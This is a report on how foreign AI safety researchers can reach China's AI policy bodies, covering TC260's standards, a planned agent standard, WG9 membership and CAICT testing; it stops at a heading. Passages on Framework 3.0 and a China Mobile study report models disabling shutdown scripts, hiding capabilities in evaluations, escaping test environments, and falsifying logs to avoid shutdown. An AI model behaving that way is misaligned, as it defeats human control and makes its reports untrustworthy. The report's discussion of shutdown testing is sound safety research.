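# Points of access to China's AI policymaking for foreign safety researchers

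## Who makes AI policy in China and how advice reaches them

Many bodies govern AI in China: commissions of the Communist Party, the cabinet, half a dozen ministries and agencies, and the technical committees that serve them. The country has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised faster work on one, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, the binding rules are narrower regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, supported by many technical standards. In August a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

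Foreign researchers who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from advanced systems, sometimes produce work that matters to the people writing China's AI rules, such as a test for a dangerous capability or evidence that a safeguard fails. They can rarely give it directly to a ministry. The Chinese experts they meet work at the institutes, laboratories, universities and committees that advise the ministries, so what happens to a foreign finding depends largely on how advice moves within the Chinese system.

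### Who sets direction and who writes the rules

Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) has a good map of the bureaucracy. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, puts the Party commissions and the State Council (the cabinet) near the top. A Party commission is a committee of senior leaders that oversees one field, such as cyberspace or science. In his account, the Party holds the real political power, but the bodies at this level seldom work on regulatory detail. Almost every AI regulation has come from the level below: the ministries, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The State Council has issued the big development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan to spread the technology through the economy.

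Some offices belong to both levels. The CAC is also the staff office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, formerly chaired by Xi Jinping and now by his chief of staff, Cai Qi. Since 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has been the staff office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which is led by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body.

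Xi seems to have left the details of the early AI rules to others. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found few of the usual signs that he had intervened. State media did not credit him with directing the rules, and the texts lack the uncompromising line he takes elsewhere. Many provisions originated with think tanks and academics. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, largely agree and stress how freely the ministries interpret leaders' broad goals.

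Both judgements may be out of date, because AI now seems to get more attention from China's top leaders. In 2025 the Politburo held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter on Chinese policy from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to the newsletter's archive. Sheehan's rule of thumb in 2023 was that policy debate narrows as a subject becomes politically sensitive. If that has happened with AI, advisers have less room now than they had then.

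A comprehensive law would also involve the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then prioritized more pressing economic problems. The NDRC official's remarks, as quoted by Caixin, included no date.

### Which ministry handles which question

Sheehan wrote his map for American officials preparing a government dialogue with China. A researcher with a test result has different needs from a diplomat, but both deal with the same division of labour among the ministries.

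| Body | Main work on AI | Question on which Sheehan would approach it |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces most binding rules; runs the registration and pre-release testing of models | Mandatory testing, evaluation and standards for the most advanced models |
| NDRC | Plans computing infrastructure; leads the AI+ plan; reportedly coordinates the ministries | AI policy as a whole, development and governance together |
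| MOST | Advises the leadership on science strategy; funds major national projects | Where the science is heading and its long-term effects |
| MIIT | Oversees industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them | Applications and industry standards |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy, with its Department of Arms Control coordinating | International and multilateral governance |

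Other bodies have smaller roles. The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement, the Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Some outside evidence supports the foreign ministry's entry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the head of the ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side at the first China-UK dialogue on AI in May 2025.

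Sheehan calls parts of the map "(informed) speculation", because outsiders can barely see the turf fights inside the bureaucracy. The NDRC's role is the least certain part. The leadership apparently asked the agency to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this, and Sheehan does not know how the coordination works or how effective it is. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group for this, but cannot confirm it.

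Public evidence fits this account reasonably well. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of bureaucratic weight. The NDRC and other departments also jointly issued the plan for international AI cooperation described in Global Times's *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), and an NDRC official spoke for the coming AI law. However, the law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in China*, lists the CAC as the lead authority that coordinates with other departments on AI governance. Both may be right if the CAC coordinates with other departments on its own rules while the NDRC tries to balance AI policy as a whole.

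Influence also shifts between ministries, and experts have misjudged where it would go. MOST led in the years after 2017, the CAC dominated from 2020, and the NDRC rose after ChatGPT's release led China's leaders to believe the country was behind. In 2023 Sheehan thought MOST might regain ground as regulators turned to the underlying technology, and in April 2025 Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected both MOST and MIIT to gain. MIIT has gained in at least one area. It took the lead from MOST on the final 2025 rules for ethics reviews of research, so someone relying on a 2021 account of the ministries would take a paper on AI ethics to the wrong one. Sheehan now describes MOST's role in domestic regulation as largely indirect.

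### The double meaning of anquan

All of these bodies say they want AI to be *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warns that the word is used for three different concerns: the extreme risks that foreign safety researchers have in mind, the cybersecurity of models, and the control of politically sensitive content. When the CAC first made companies assess the *anquan* of their algorithms, it mainly wanted to stop the spread of unwelcome content. For years, when China's leaders said AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", they were referring to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. An official who agrees that AI *anquan* is a priority may therefore be thinking of political content, such as what a chatbot says about Taiwan.

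The meaning of *anquan* is often clear from context. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the drafters had put the phrase in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and had dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, but he could not tell which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a commentary in the *People's Daily* came closer to describing the risks of frontier systems, the most capable models.

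The CAC's concerns have since widened beyond content control, which remains one of them. Sheehan wrote in 2026 that over roughly two years the agency and its subordinate bodies had taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites a 2025 framework from two of those subordinate bodies as evidence of growing worry about loss of control over AI. In September 2026, Concordia AI published a brief with a headline about the regulator's warnings on loss of control and on AI combined with biology.

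### How advice moves up

Sheehan's 2023 paper describes the process as a policy funnel. It starts with a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine what kind of problem officials take it to be. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of them into rules. Proposals move back and forth between these stages, and most of the work on AI policy has happened in the last two. Academics have more influence on this process than they do in the United States. They fill the government's advisory bodies, as Sheehan observed in 2024, while Chinese technology executives are less eager and less able to steer public debate.

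The most direct way to give advice is to help draft a regulation. The CAC writes its own regulations but often borrows experts from think tanks attached to other ministries. CAICT, MIIT's research institute, has worked closely with the CAC. Once a draft is ready, the CAC brings in other ministries as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in enforcing the regulation.

Ministries also commission research. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that officials invite universities and institutes to comment on policy through commissioned reports (*keti*, 课题). They list the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, two Tsinghua University institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the institutions active in AI policy. A foreign result would presumably enter such a report through members of the commissioned Chinese team who had read it or worked on it with the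 foreign researcher.

Advice from expert committees is the easiest to trace. In 2019 MOST set up a committee on AI governance, made up of ministry officials and scholars from government-linked institutes. Its chair was Xue Lan of Tsinghua, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls an important external adviser to the State Council. In September 2021 the committee issued a set of ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". At the time, this was soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative containing nearly the same words. Sheehan treats this as an echo of the committee's norms. The similar wording makes that reading reasonable but doesn't prove that the idea came from the committee, since human control of AI was a common theme in international debate by 2023.

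Internal reports are much harder to trace. Well-placed experts can send recommendations directly to the ministries that draft regulations, through what Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the *pishi* (批示) process. A *pishi* is an official's written comment on a document, and a favourable one can prompt subordinates to act. Outsiders normally see neither the report nor the comment, so most claims of influence by this route depend on what insiders choose to disclose.

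A few scientists brief China's leaders in person. Gao Wen, a laboratory director and Peking University dean, led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI. Three years later, he and his co-authors argued in a paper that an AI that kept improving itself would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and that summer warned publicly of losing control of self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference. Both warnings came after the briefings, so they are not evidence of what the Politburo heard.

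Advice also reaches policymakers through the drafting of standards. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The lower layers matter because regulations tend to be vague. After the CAC issued its generative AI rules in 2023, TC260, a national standards committee that works closely with the CAC, wrote the detailed documents that gave developers a clearer path to compliance. Scholars and company engineers take part in drafting standards. This is probably the most natural point of entry for a technical researcher, because the drafters need tests that work.

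Public comment on draft rules is the last route, and the only one where anyone can compare the text before and after. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no maker of a large language model could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much softer, and Singer and Sheehan found many of the experts' suggestions in it. The weak economy and the leadership's desire for Chinese firms to catch up also contributed to the change. More recently, the CAC softened several requirements in the final text of its rule on AI companions and tightened others that protect children, as Concordia AI reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It is not known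 whose comments influenced that rule.

Legal scholars go further and write whole draft laws in the hope that the legislature will borrow from them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek caution that such drafts have fared very differently in neighbouring fields. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group that published a model AI law in 2024 drew on the EU's AI Act for its tiers of regulation and treatment of open-source models, so foreign ideas do reach these drafts even when no foreigners help write them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also argue that Chinese experts meet their foreign peers more often than officials do, and that their shared concerns help explain why Chinese and foreign rules converge in places. That seems plausible, although regulators facing the same technology would converge somewhat without any contact.

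### Openness and influence

Whether a body is worth a foreign researcher's time depends partly on how open it is to foreigners. Openness can range from letting them attend an event, to letting them comment on a draft or co-author a report, to giving them a seat. Assessing it requires both the written rules of participation and the names of foreigners the body has actually admitted, since a committee can be open on paper and have no foreign member.

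The other is influence, or how far the body's work shows up in binding rules, official standards or leaders' decisions. Researchers can assess this by checking whom the body reports to and which of its outputs became official. A short reporting line gives a body's work a good chance of being read, but doesn't mean its advice will be adopted.

Openness to foreigners and influence on policy don't always go together. The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, and in November 2024 it set up an AI committee there whose members include foreign academics and executives from IBM, SAP and Cisco. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge later co-led a report on global AI safety for the conference with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and about 40 experts from Chinese and international institutions contributed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This gives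 foreign experts considerable access very near the main regulator, and they will have had influence if something from the report appears in a rule or a standard. MOST's expert committee is nearly the reverse case. Its wording matches a leader's initiative, which suggests influence, but its members come from Chinese institutions, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek.

Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around the 2025 World AI Conference. His reception is also a poor guide to what other researchers can expect, because he is famous and has a Nobel Prize.

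### The 2024 list of counterparts

In late 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an earlier attempt to tell foreigners whom to approach, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Britain and the United States had founded government AI safety institutes (AISIs) a year before, and China had not. The think tank's researchers searched English-language reporting, Chinese search results and Chinese government websites for government-linked bodies that did at least one of a safety institute's three jobs. They judged five to be the most promising.

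| Body | Technical research and evaluations | Standards | International cooperation | Recommended topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation |
| TC260 | | ✓ | | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | | | ✓ | International cooperation |
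| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | International cooperation |

The list is out of date because it predates two bodies: the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that has represented China to foreign safety institutes since early 2025, and WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in spring 2026. A tick means that a body did that kind of work. The researchers treated government links as a sign of likely influence and did not trace which outputs became official.

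The 2024 researchers also advised against the CAC as a counterpart because of its central role in censorship, though they granted that it would probably be the agency to block an unsafe model. In 2026, Sheehan named the CAC as the best counterpart on mandatory testing. The recommendations differ mostly because the 2024 researchers were asking whom a safety institute should want to work with, and worried about handing sensitive technology to a censor, while Sheehan was asking who has the authority. A foreign researcher has to answer both questions, and the 2024 objection still applies to anything that would also help the CAC police speech.

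Sheehan warns that the people best placed to engage with Americans "often don't hold real power within the system", and that those who do hold it often lack the experience or inclination to deal with outsiders. The CAC is an example of the second group. It has a direct line to Cai Qi but, as far as Sheehan knows, little practice in talking to foreign officials about technical questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* (2026), a briefing on the planned official dialogue, makes a related argument that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", where those who know how to test models lack the power to act on the results. This supports Sheehan only in part, because it concerns technical knowledge rather than contact with foreigners. Sheehan's warning describes a tendency, and a body that admits foreigners and whose texts become official would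 be an exception. The most likely place to find one is among the advisory institutes and standards committees, a level below the ministries he was mainly writing about.

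## TC260, the committee that writes AI safety standards

Of China's many standards committees, TC260 is the closest to the CAC, the main AI regulator. TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the state agency for standards, but its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). Sheehan also counts the committee among the CAC's subordinate organisations. SESEC (Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China) is a project that follows Chinese standard-setting with funding from the European Commission and European standards bodies. Its staff attend some of TC260's meetings, which makes its reports unusually useful to outsiders. As of April 2026, TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was working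 on over 80 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

TC260 needs good tests, because a standard is of little use unless companies can check whether they meet it. Foreign researchers can offer such tests, but getting them to the drafters is harder, because only organisations registered in China can join the group that writes TC260's AI standards, and its members discuss drafts months before the public sees them.

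### How a voluntary standard becomes a required test

Under China's Standardization Law, companies must meet mandatory national standards (numbered GB) and may choose whether to follow recommended ones (GB/T). Standards committees also produce national guidance documents (GB/Z), and TC260 issues its own, less formal practice guides. The letter in the middle of an approved project's plan number is Q for a mandatory standard, T for a recommended one and Z for guidance.

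News reports tend to call all of these documents standards, so that letter is worth checking. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reported the release of seven national standards on how AI agents connect with one another. Six months earlier, SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) had listed as guidance a seven-part series on the same subject. Experts on the committee in charge, which is separate from TC260, said such guidance might later become a recommended or even a mandatory standard.

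A recommended standard gains force when a regulator uses it. Sheehan notes that technical standards set out what the CAC's pre-release tests of models involve. A developer could in theory ignore the standard, but few companies would want to, because they would then have to convince the regulator in some other way that their model complies with a vaguely worded rule.

Home security cameras are a simpler example of the same process. In November 2025 the CAC published a draft labelling scheme for internet-connected products. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide for cameras, to serve as the basis for testing under the scheme. Within weeks, a TC260 working group was discussing a proposal for a national standard based on the guide.

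Under the Standardization Law, nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet a mandatory standard. The proposed mandatory standard for AI agents would give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, according to the *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* (2026), an industry newspaper. Because a mandatory standard is binding, getting a proposal into its text is more valuable, and companies have more reason to oppose requirements that would be expensive or hard to meet.

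### The agent standard, from proposal to approval

The CAC proposed a mandatory standard on the security of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, for instance by opening apps, running code or sending messages. The TC260 working group on AI discussed the proposal during the committee's "Standards Week" in Zhuhai, from 31 March to 3 April 2026. The proposal covers agents that can use other software and that run on phones, computers and wearable devices or in the cloud.

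Some participants objected to making the standard mandatory, arguing that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and binding rules at this stage could hold back innovation. The Standardization Administration nevertheless approved it as a mandatory project on 27 June, in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Of the 29 mandatory standards in the notice, the agent standard has the longest schedule, at 18 months, and is the only one with a planned English version.

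| Stage | What happens | Timing for the agent standard |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The CAC proposes the standard and the working group discusses an early draft | 31 March to 3 April 2026 |
| Project approval | The Standardization Administration issues a plan number and names the drafters | 27 June 2026, about 12 weeks later |
| Drafting | The drafting group prepares a text for consultation | From June 2026, with no separate deadline |
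| Public comment | Outsiders send in comments | Probably about 60 days, as for other recent TC260 drafts |
| Technical review | The drafters revise the text and experts review it | Before the 18 months end in late December 2027 |
| Approval | The state approves and publishes the standard | After the review |

The CAC is in charge of the project and has assigned the work to TC260. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting group. The other members are the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute that is also TC260's secretariat, and CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cybersecurity emergencies. Anyone who wants to change the text has to persuade people at these three organisations or at the CAC.

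The drafters also had a text almost three months before the project officially existed, since the agenda for the Zhuhai meeting listed the agent standard as a draft. According to SESEC, the draft covered the identification of agents, their permissions and use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, monitoring, and "anomaly blocking and emergency shutdown". A researcher who waited for the consultation would be responding to a text that the drafters had been working on since at least the spring.

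Other projects suggest how long the later stages take. In April, members of the same working group discussed a draft on how to classify and grade the security of AI applications. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reported that the draft was public by late July, a little under four months after that discussion. TC260 published seven other drafts on 26 August and took comments until 25 October, according to USITO (2026), an association of US technology companies.

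A mandatory standard can also move faster than the agent standard. At the same meeting in Zhuhai, the group's leaders said they expected its other mandatory standard, on AI companions, to be approved for publication in April 2027, about a year after the meeting. That standard accompanies the CAC's regulation on AI companions, which has been in force since July 2026. The drafters had to revise the standard heavily after the final regulation came out in April 2026, so anyone proposing a change to a standard of this kind should also follow the regulation behind it.

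### WG9 and who may join it

Working Group 9 (WG9) discussed both mandatory standards. English sources call it the working group on AI security or AI safety, depending on how they translate *anquan*. Its job is to survey AI safety standards, propose a system for them and write them. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group.

TC260 invited organisations to join on 20 March 2026, and WG9 held its first meeting during the Standards Week that began on 31 March, so an organisation that wanted to take part from the start had less than two weeks to apply. SESEC reported in April that WG9 had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Concordia AI announced its admission in its spring newsletter, so it was still possible to join very late or after the first meeting.

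The second plenary took place in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Attendance was more than twice the membership reported in April, so either the group had grown very quickly or it let non-members attend, which would be good for outsiders.

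Applicants must be companies, universities, research institutes or other bodies that are registered in China and have the status of a legal person, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). They must also work in a related field and accept TC260's articles of association and its rules for working groups. These conditions settle most cases:

| Applicant | Can it join WG9? |
|---|---|
| An individual researcher, Chinese or foreign | No |
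| A foreign university, company or charity with no Chinese legal entity | No |
| A foreign organisation's representative office in China | No, because Chinese law does not treat such offices as legal persons |
| A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary | Yes, and several have joined |
| A joint-venture university registered in China as a legal person | Probably, if it works in a related field |

The conditions apply to organisations, and none concerns the nationality of the people a member sends. A member that wanted to send a foreign employee might therefore be able to, though TC260 might object.

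Member organisations can see drafts early, comment on them in meetings and, if they join a drafting group, help write the text. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts of a recommended standard on large language models, published in December 2025. That work took place in a different Chinese committee, which handles general AI standards, so the example is encouraging but doesn't prove that a foreign firm could do the same in WG9.

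Under the general rules for Chinese technical committees, only TC260's appointed members vote on the finished text of a recommended standard. An organisation in WG9 can therefore work on a standard for a year and have no vote on the final text, unless one of its people also sits on TC260. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the working group gives to an objection from a foreign-owned member.

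WG9 is therefore open to foreign companies with a Chinese subsidiary but closed to almost all AI safety researchers outside China. SESEC's staff have attended its meetings as outsiders, but they represent a long-running European project, so an individual researcher can't count on the same treatment.

### What the Safety Governance Framework says about loss of control

TC260's broadest statement on AI risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended measures that it has published every September since 2024. The framework is not binding. In state broadcaster CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The framework is also evidence of what people close to the CAC take seriously. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*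 (2026) reports that TC260 developed the latest version under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and two state bodies that specialise in internet policy and data.

Version 1.0 of the framework came out on 9 September 2024. It listed the risks that AI might become uncontrollable in future and that people might misuse it for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but few of its technical measures dealt with these dangers, as Concordia AI pointed out in *AI Safety in China #17*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a "toolbox" whose main value was in preparing for more detailed rules. TC260's English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), also promotes international cooperation and the sharing of best practices. A foreign researcher can cite this when explaining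 why they are approaching a Chinese institution.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the original, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading their severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Sheehan and Singer saw growing worry about loss of control in this version, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how governments could prepare for AI disasters, notes that the framework recognises the threat of an AI that escapes its creators' control and gathers resources, and quotes the framework's call for "consensus-based guidelines for addressing catastrophic risks of AI".

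The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dates from 14 September 2026 and is more concrete. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether its development will outpace people's ability to foresee and manage it. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that refused users' instructions to stop and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. It also describes models that hid their abilities during evaluations, and others that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. According to the box, such behaviour creates new problems for controlling and interrupting AI, and for the effectiveness of safety evaluations.

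TC260's standards have so far been more cautious than its framework. A week after version 2.0 of the framework appeared, the committee published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. The guide covered harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but did not mention loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

WG9's first programme has a similar gap. Sheehan writes that the risk categories in version 2.0 have become the roadmap for batches of new standards, many led by WG9. The clearest example is the standard on classifying and grading AI applications, which takes up the grading idea that 2.0 introduced. None of the other items on the April agenda was about loss of control as such. Most were practical and near-term: government use of large models, AI companions, AI-written code, safe training data, the detection of AI-generated content and the protection of minors.

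The two are converging on agents. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. In the spring the committee published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the report dealt with ordinary problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. However, Concordia AI noted that it also recommended limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", and took these as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. A researcher who works on loss of control will probably get further with TC260 by writing about agents than about catastrophe.

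### Getting a shutdown test into the agent standard

Suppose a researcher at a foreign university has developed a test of whether people can stop an AI agent. The tester gives the agent a long task on an isolated computer and sends a stop command halfway through. The agent passes if it halts and fails if it continues by some other means, starts a copy of itself or tampers with the stop mechanism. The researcher wants the mandatory agent standard to include this test.

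The proposal has a good chance of interesting the drafters. Their early text already included emergency shutdown, so the researcher doesn't have to convince them that agents need an off switch. But a company could meet a simple shutdown requirement by adding a stop button. The proposed test would show whether the button still works when the agent could finish its task by disabling it, a failure that Framework 3.0 describes. According to the *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, the standard is also supposed to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check. A shutdown test also wouldn't help censors, as much other work on model safety could.

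There are four plausible ways to put the test forward.

| Route | Who presents the test | When | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A WG9 member | A foreign company's Chinese unit, or a Chinese member such as Concordia AI | Before the consultation draft is finished | The member doesn't want to propose it |
| A Chinese co-author | A Chinese scientist with links to the drafters | Before the consultation draft, allowing months for joint work | The paper never reaches the drafters |
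| Public comment | The researcher, or an industry association | Probably about 60 days, ending well before December 2027 | The drafters consider it too late for a new test |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts chosen by the researcher's national standards body | Over several years | China borrows the outline and leaves out the test |

The most direct route is through a member, because members can speak while the text is still changing. Concordia AI is more likely to be interested than Microsoft or Amazon, the obvious candidates, because it works on severe AI risks and has no agents to sell. A company that sells agents in China would be asking the government to impose a new test on its own products, when others in the industry already think the standard premature. A foreign-owned company may also prefer not to draw attention to itself. However, Concordia AI isn't in the drafting group, so it would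 still have to persuade China Mobile or one of the other two drafters.

A Chinese co-author could get closer to the drafters. Working with the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, China Mobile's own researchers tested ten leading models as agents in situations where only harmful actions would complete a task. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to Concordia AI's summary. Faced with possible shutdown, agents sometimes falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A joint paper that turned this result into a repeatable shutdown test would give the drafters evidence from inside the company leading work on the standard. But China Mobile is very large, and the researchers who ran the tests may never have met the people writing the standard.

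The researcher could also reach China Mobile's specialists through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen et al., 2026), a draft that four China Mobile employees submitted to the IETF in July 2026, proposes 55 measures of agent security. Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists and comment on a draft, so the researcher could suggest a shutdown measure without belonging to a Chinese organisation. The draft has no official standing and will expire on 6 January 2027 unless its authors renew it, but a useful technical comment would be a natural way to start a conversation with them.

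The researcher can submit a public comment without a partner. The comment can be sent directly, in Chinese, with proposed wording and a short description of the test, or passed to an association such as USITO that collects comments from its members. When the CAC softened its generative AI rules after consultation in 2023, companies and scholars had mostly been asking for relief from impossible requirements. Persuading drafters to add a new test at this stage is harder, because they would have to check, in limited time, that it works and that companies can carry it out. If the project keeps to its 18 months, the consultation has to open by about the early autumn of 2027 to leave room for comments and review. It could open much sooner, so the first step is to check whether it has already begun.

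SC 42 is the international committee on AI standards run jointly by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Foreign experts join it through their national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States. Each participating country has a "mirror committee" at home that prepares its positions. Over 100 experts from China's mirror committee take part in SC 42's work. They hold several leading posts and have led the writing of six published international standards, including ISO/IEC TS 8200 on the controllability of automated AI systems. CESI runs the mirror committee's secretariat, so someone who proposed a shutdown test at SC 42 would be dealing with an institution that also runs TC260's secretariat and is one of the three drafters of the agent standard.

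The shutdown test might not carry over from an international standard to a Chinese one. In December 2025 the mirror committee discussed a Chinese standard on the risks of generative AI. Its drafters from Alibaba Cloud were also contributing to an international standard on the same subject and had started from that standard's framework. One of them said the international technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China and would need substantial changes. Many of the experts wanted to publish the Chinese version first. An earlier Chinese standard on AI risk management had likewise taken its description of the process from an ISO document and added its own model for assessing risk. The shutdown test is a technical detail, and in both cases the Chinese drafters took the general structure from abroad but wrote the technical details themselves. The official notice approving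 the agent standard also leaves blank the column for any international standard the project adopts.

SC 42 is also too slow for this standard, because an international standard usually takes years and the Chinese text is due by the end of 2027. Working through SC 42 would make more sense for a researcher who hopes to influence a later revision or wants the test used in many countries.

For the current text, the best plan is probably to work with a Chinese co-author and ask a sympathetic WG9 member to present the result. A public comment is a fallback, though the researcher can do all three. The researcher should publish the test before sharing it, partly to avoid some of the legal problems of giving unpublished technical work to a Chinese company.

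Insisting on the mandatory standard may be a mistake, however. Its drafters have to settle on minimum requirements for every company's public-facing agents, and they may prefer a short rule that people must be able to stop an agent at any time. The details of a test could go into a recommended standard instead. TC260's report on agents proposed new standards, including one on security testing and evaluation, and the committee has published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. Companies would resist a recommended standard on testing less, and if regulators used it to check compliance with the shutdown rule, developers would have to run the test anyway.

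## CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute

Besides standards, a safety test can reach Chinese AI companies through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, which has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT also publishes research on AI risks, drafts industry standards and leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies.

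CAICT designs tests, the alliance brings in companies to take them, and some of the results appear in reports that officials help write. One recent report had four authors, from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* in ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.

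### How a company gets tested

Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests, mostly for commercial reasons. Several experts consulted for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said a good score helps a company sell its products. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu.

CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety tests of 2026, scheduled them for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests covered models, development platforms, applications, infrastructure and the use of AI for security work. A company could submit, for example, a coding model or a smartphone with AI features.

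Registration seems simple. CAICT asked organisations interested in another 2026 assessment, of AI customer service platforms, to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June. That assessment measures capability and has little to do with safety, but the safety tests probably use a similar form.

### What the tests have found

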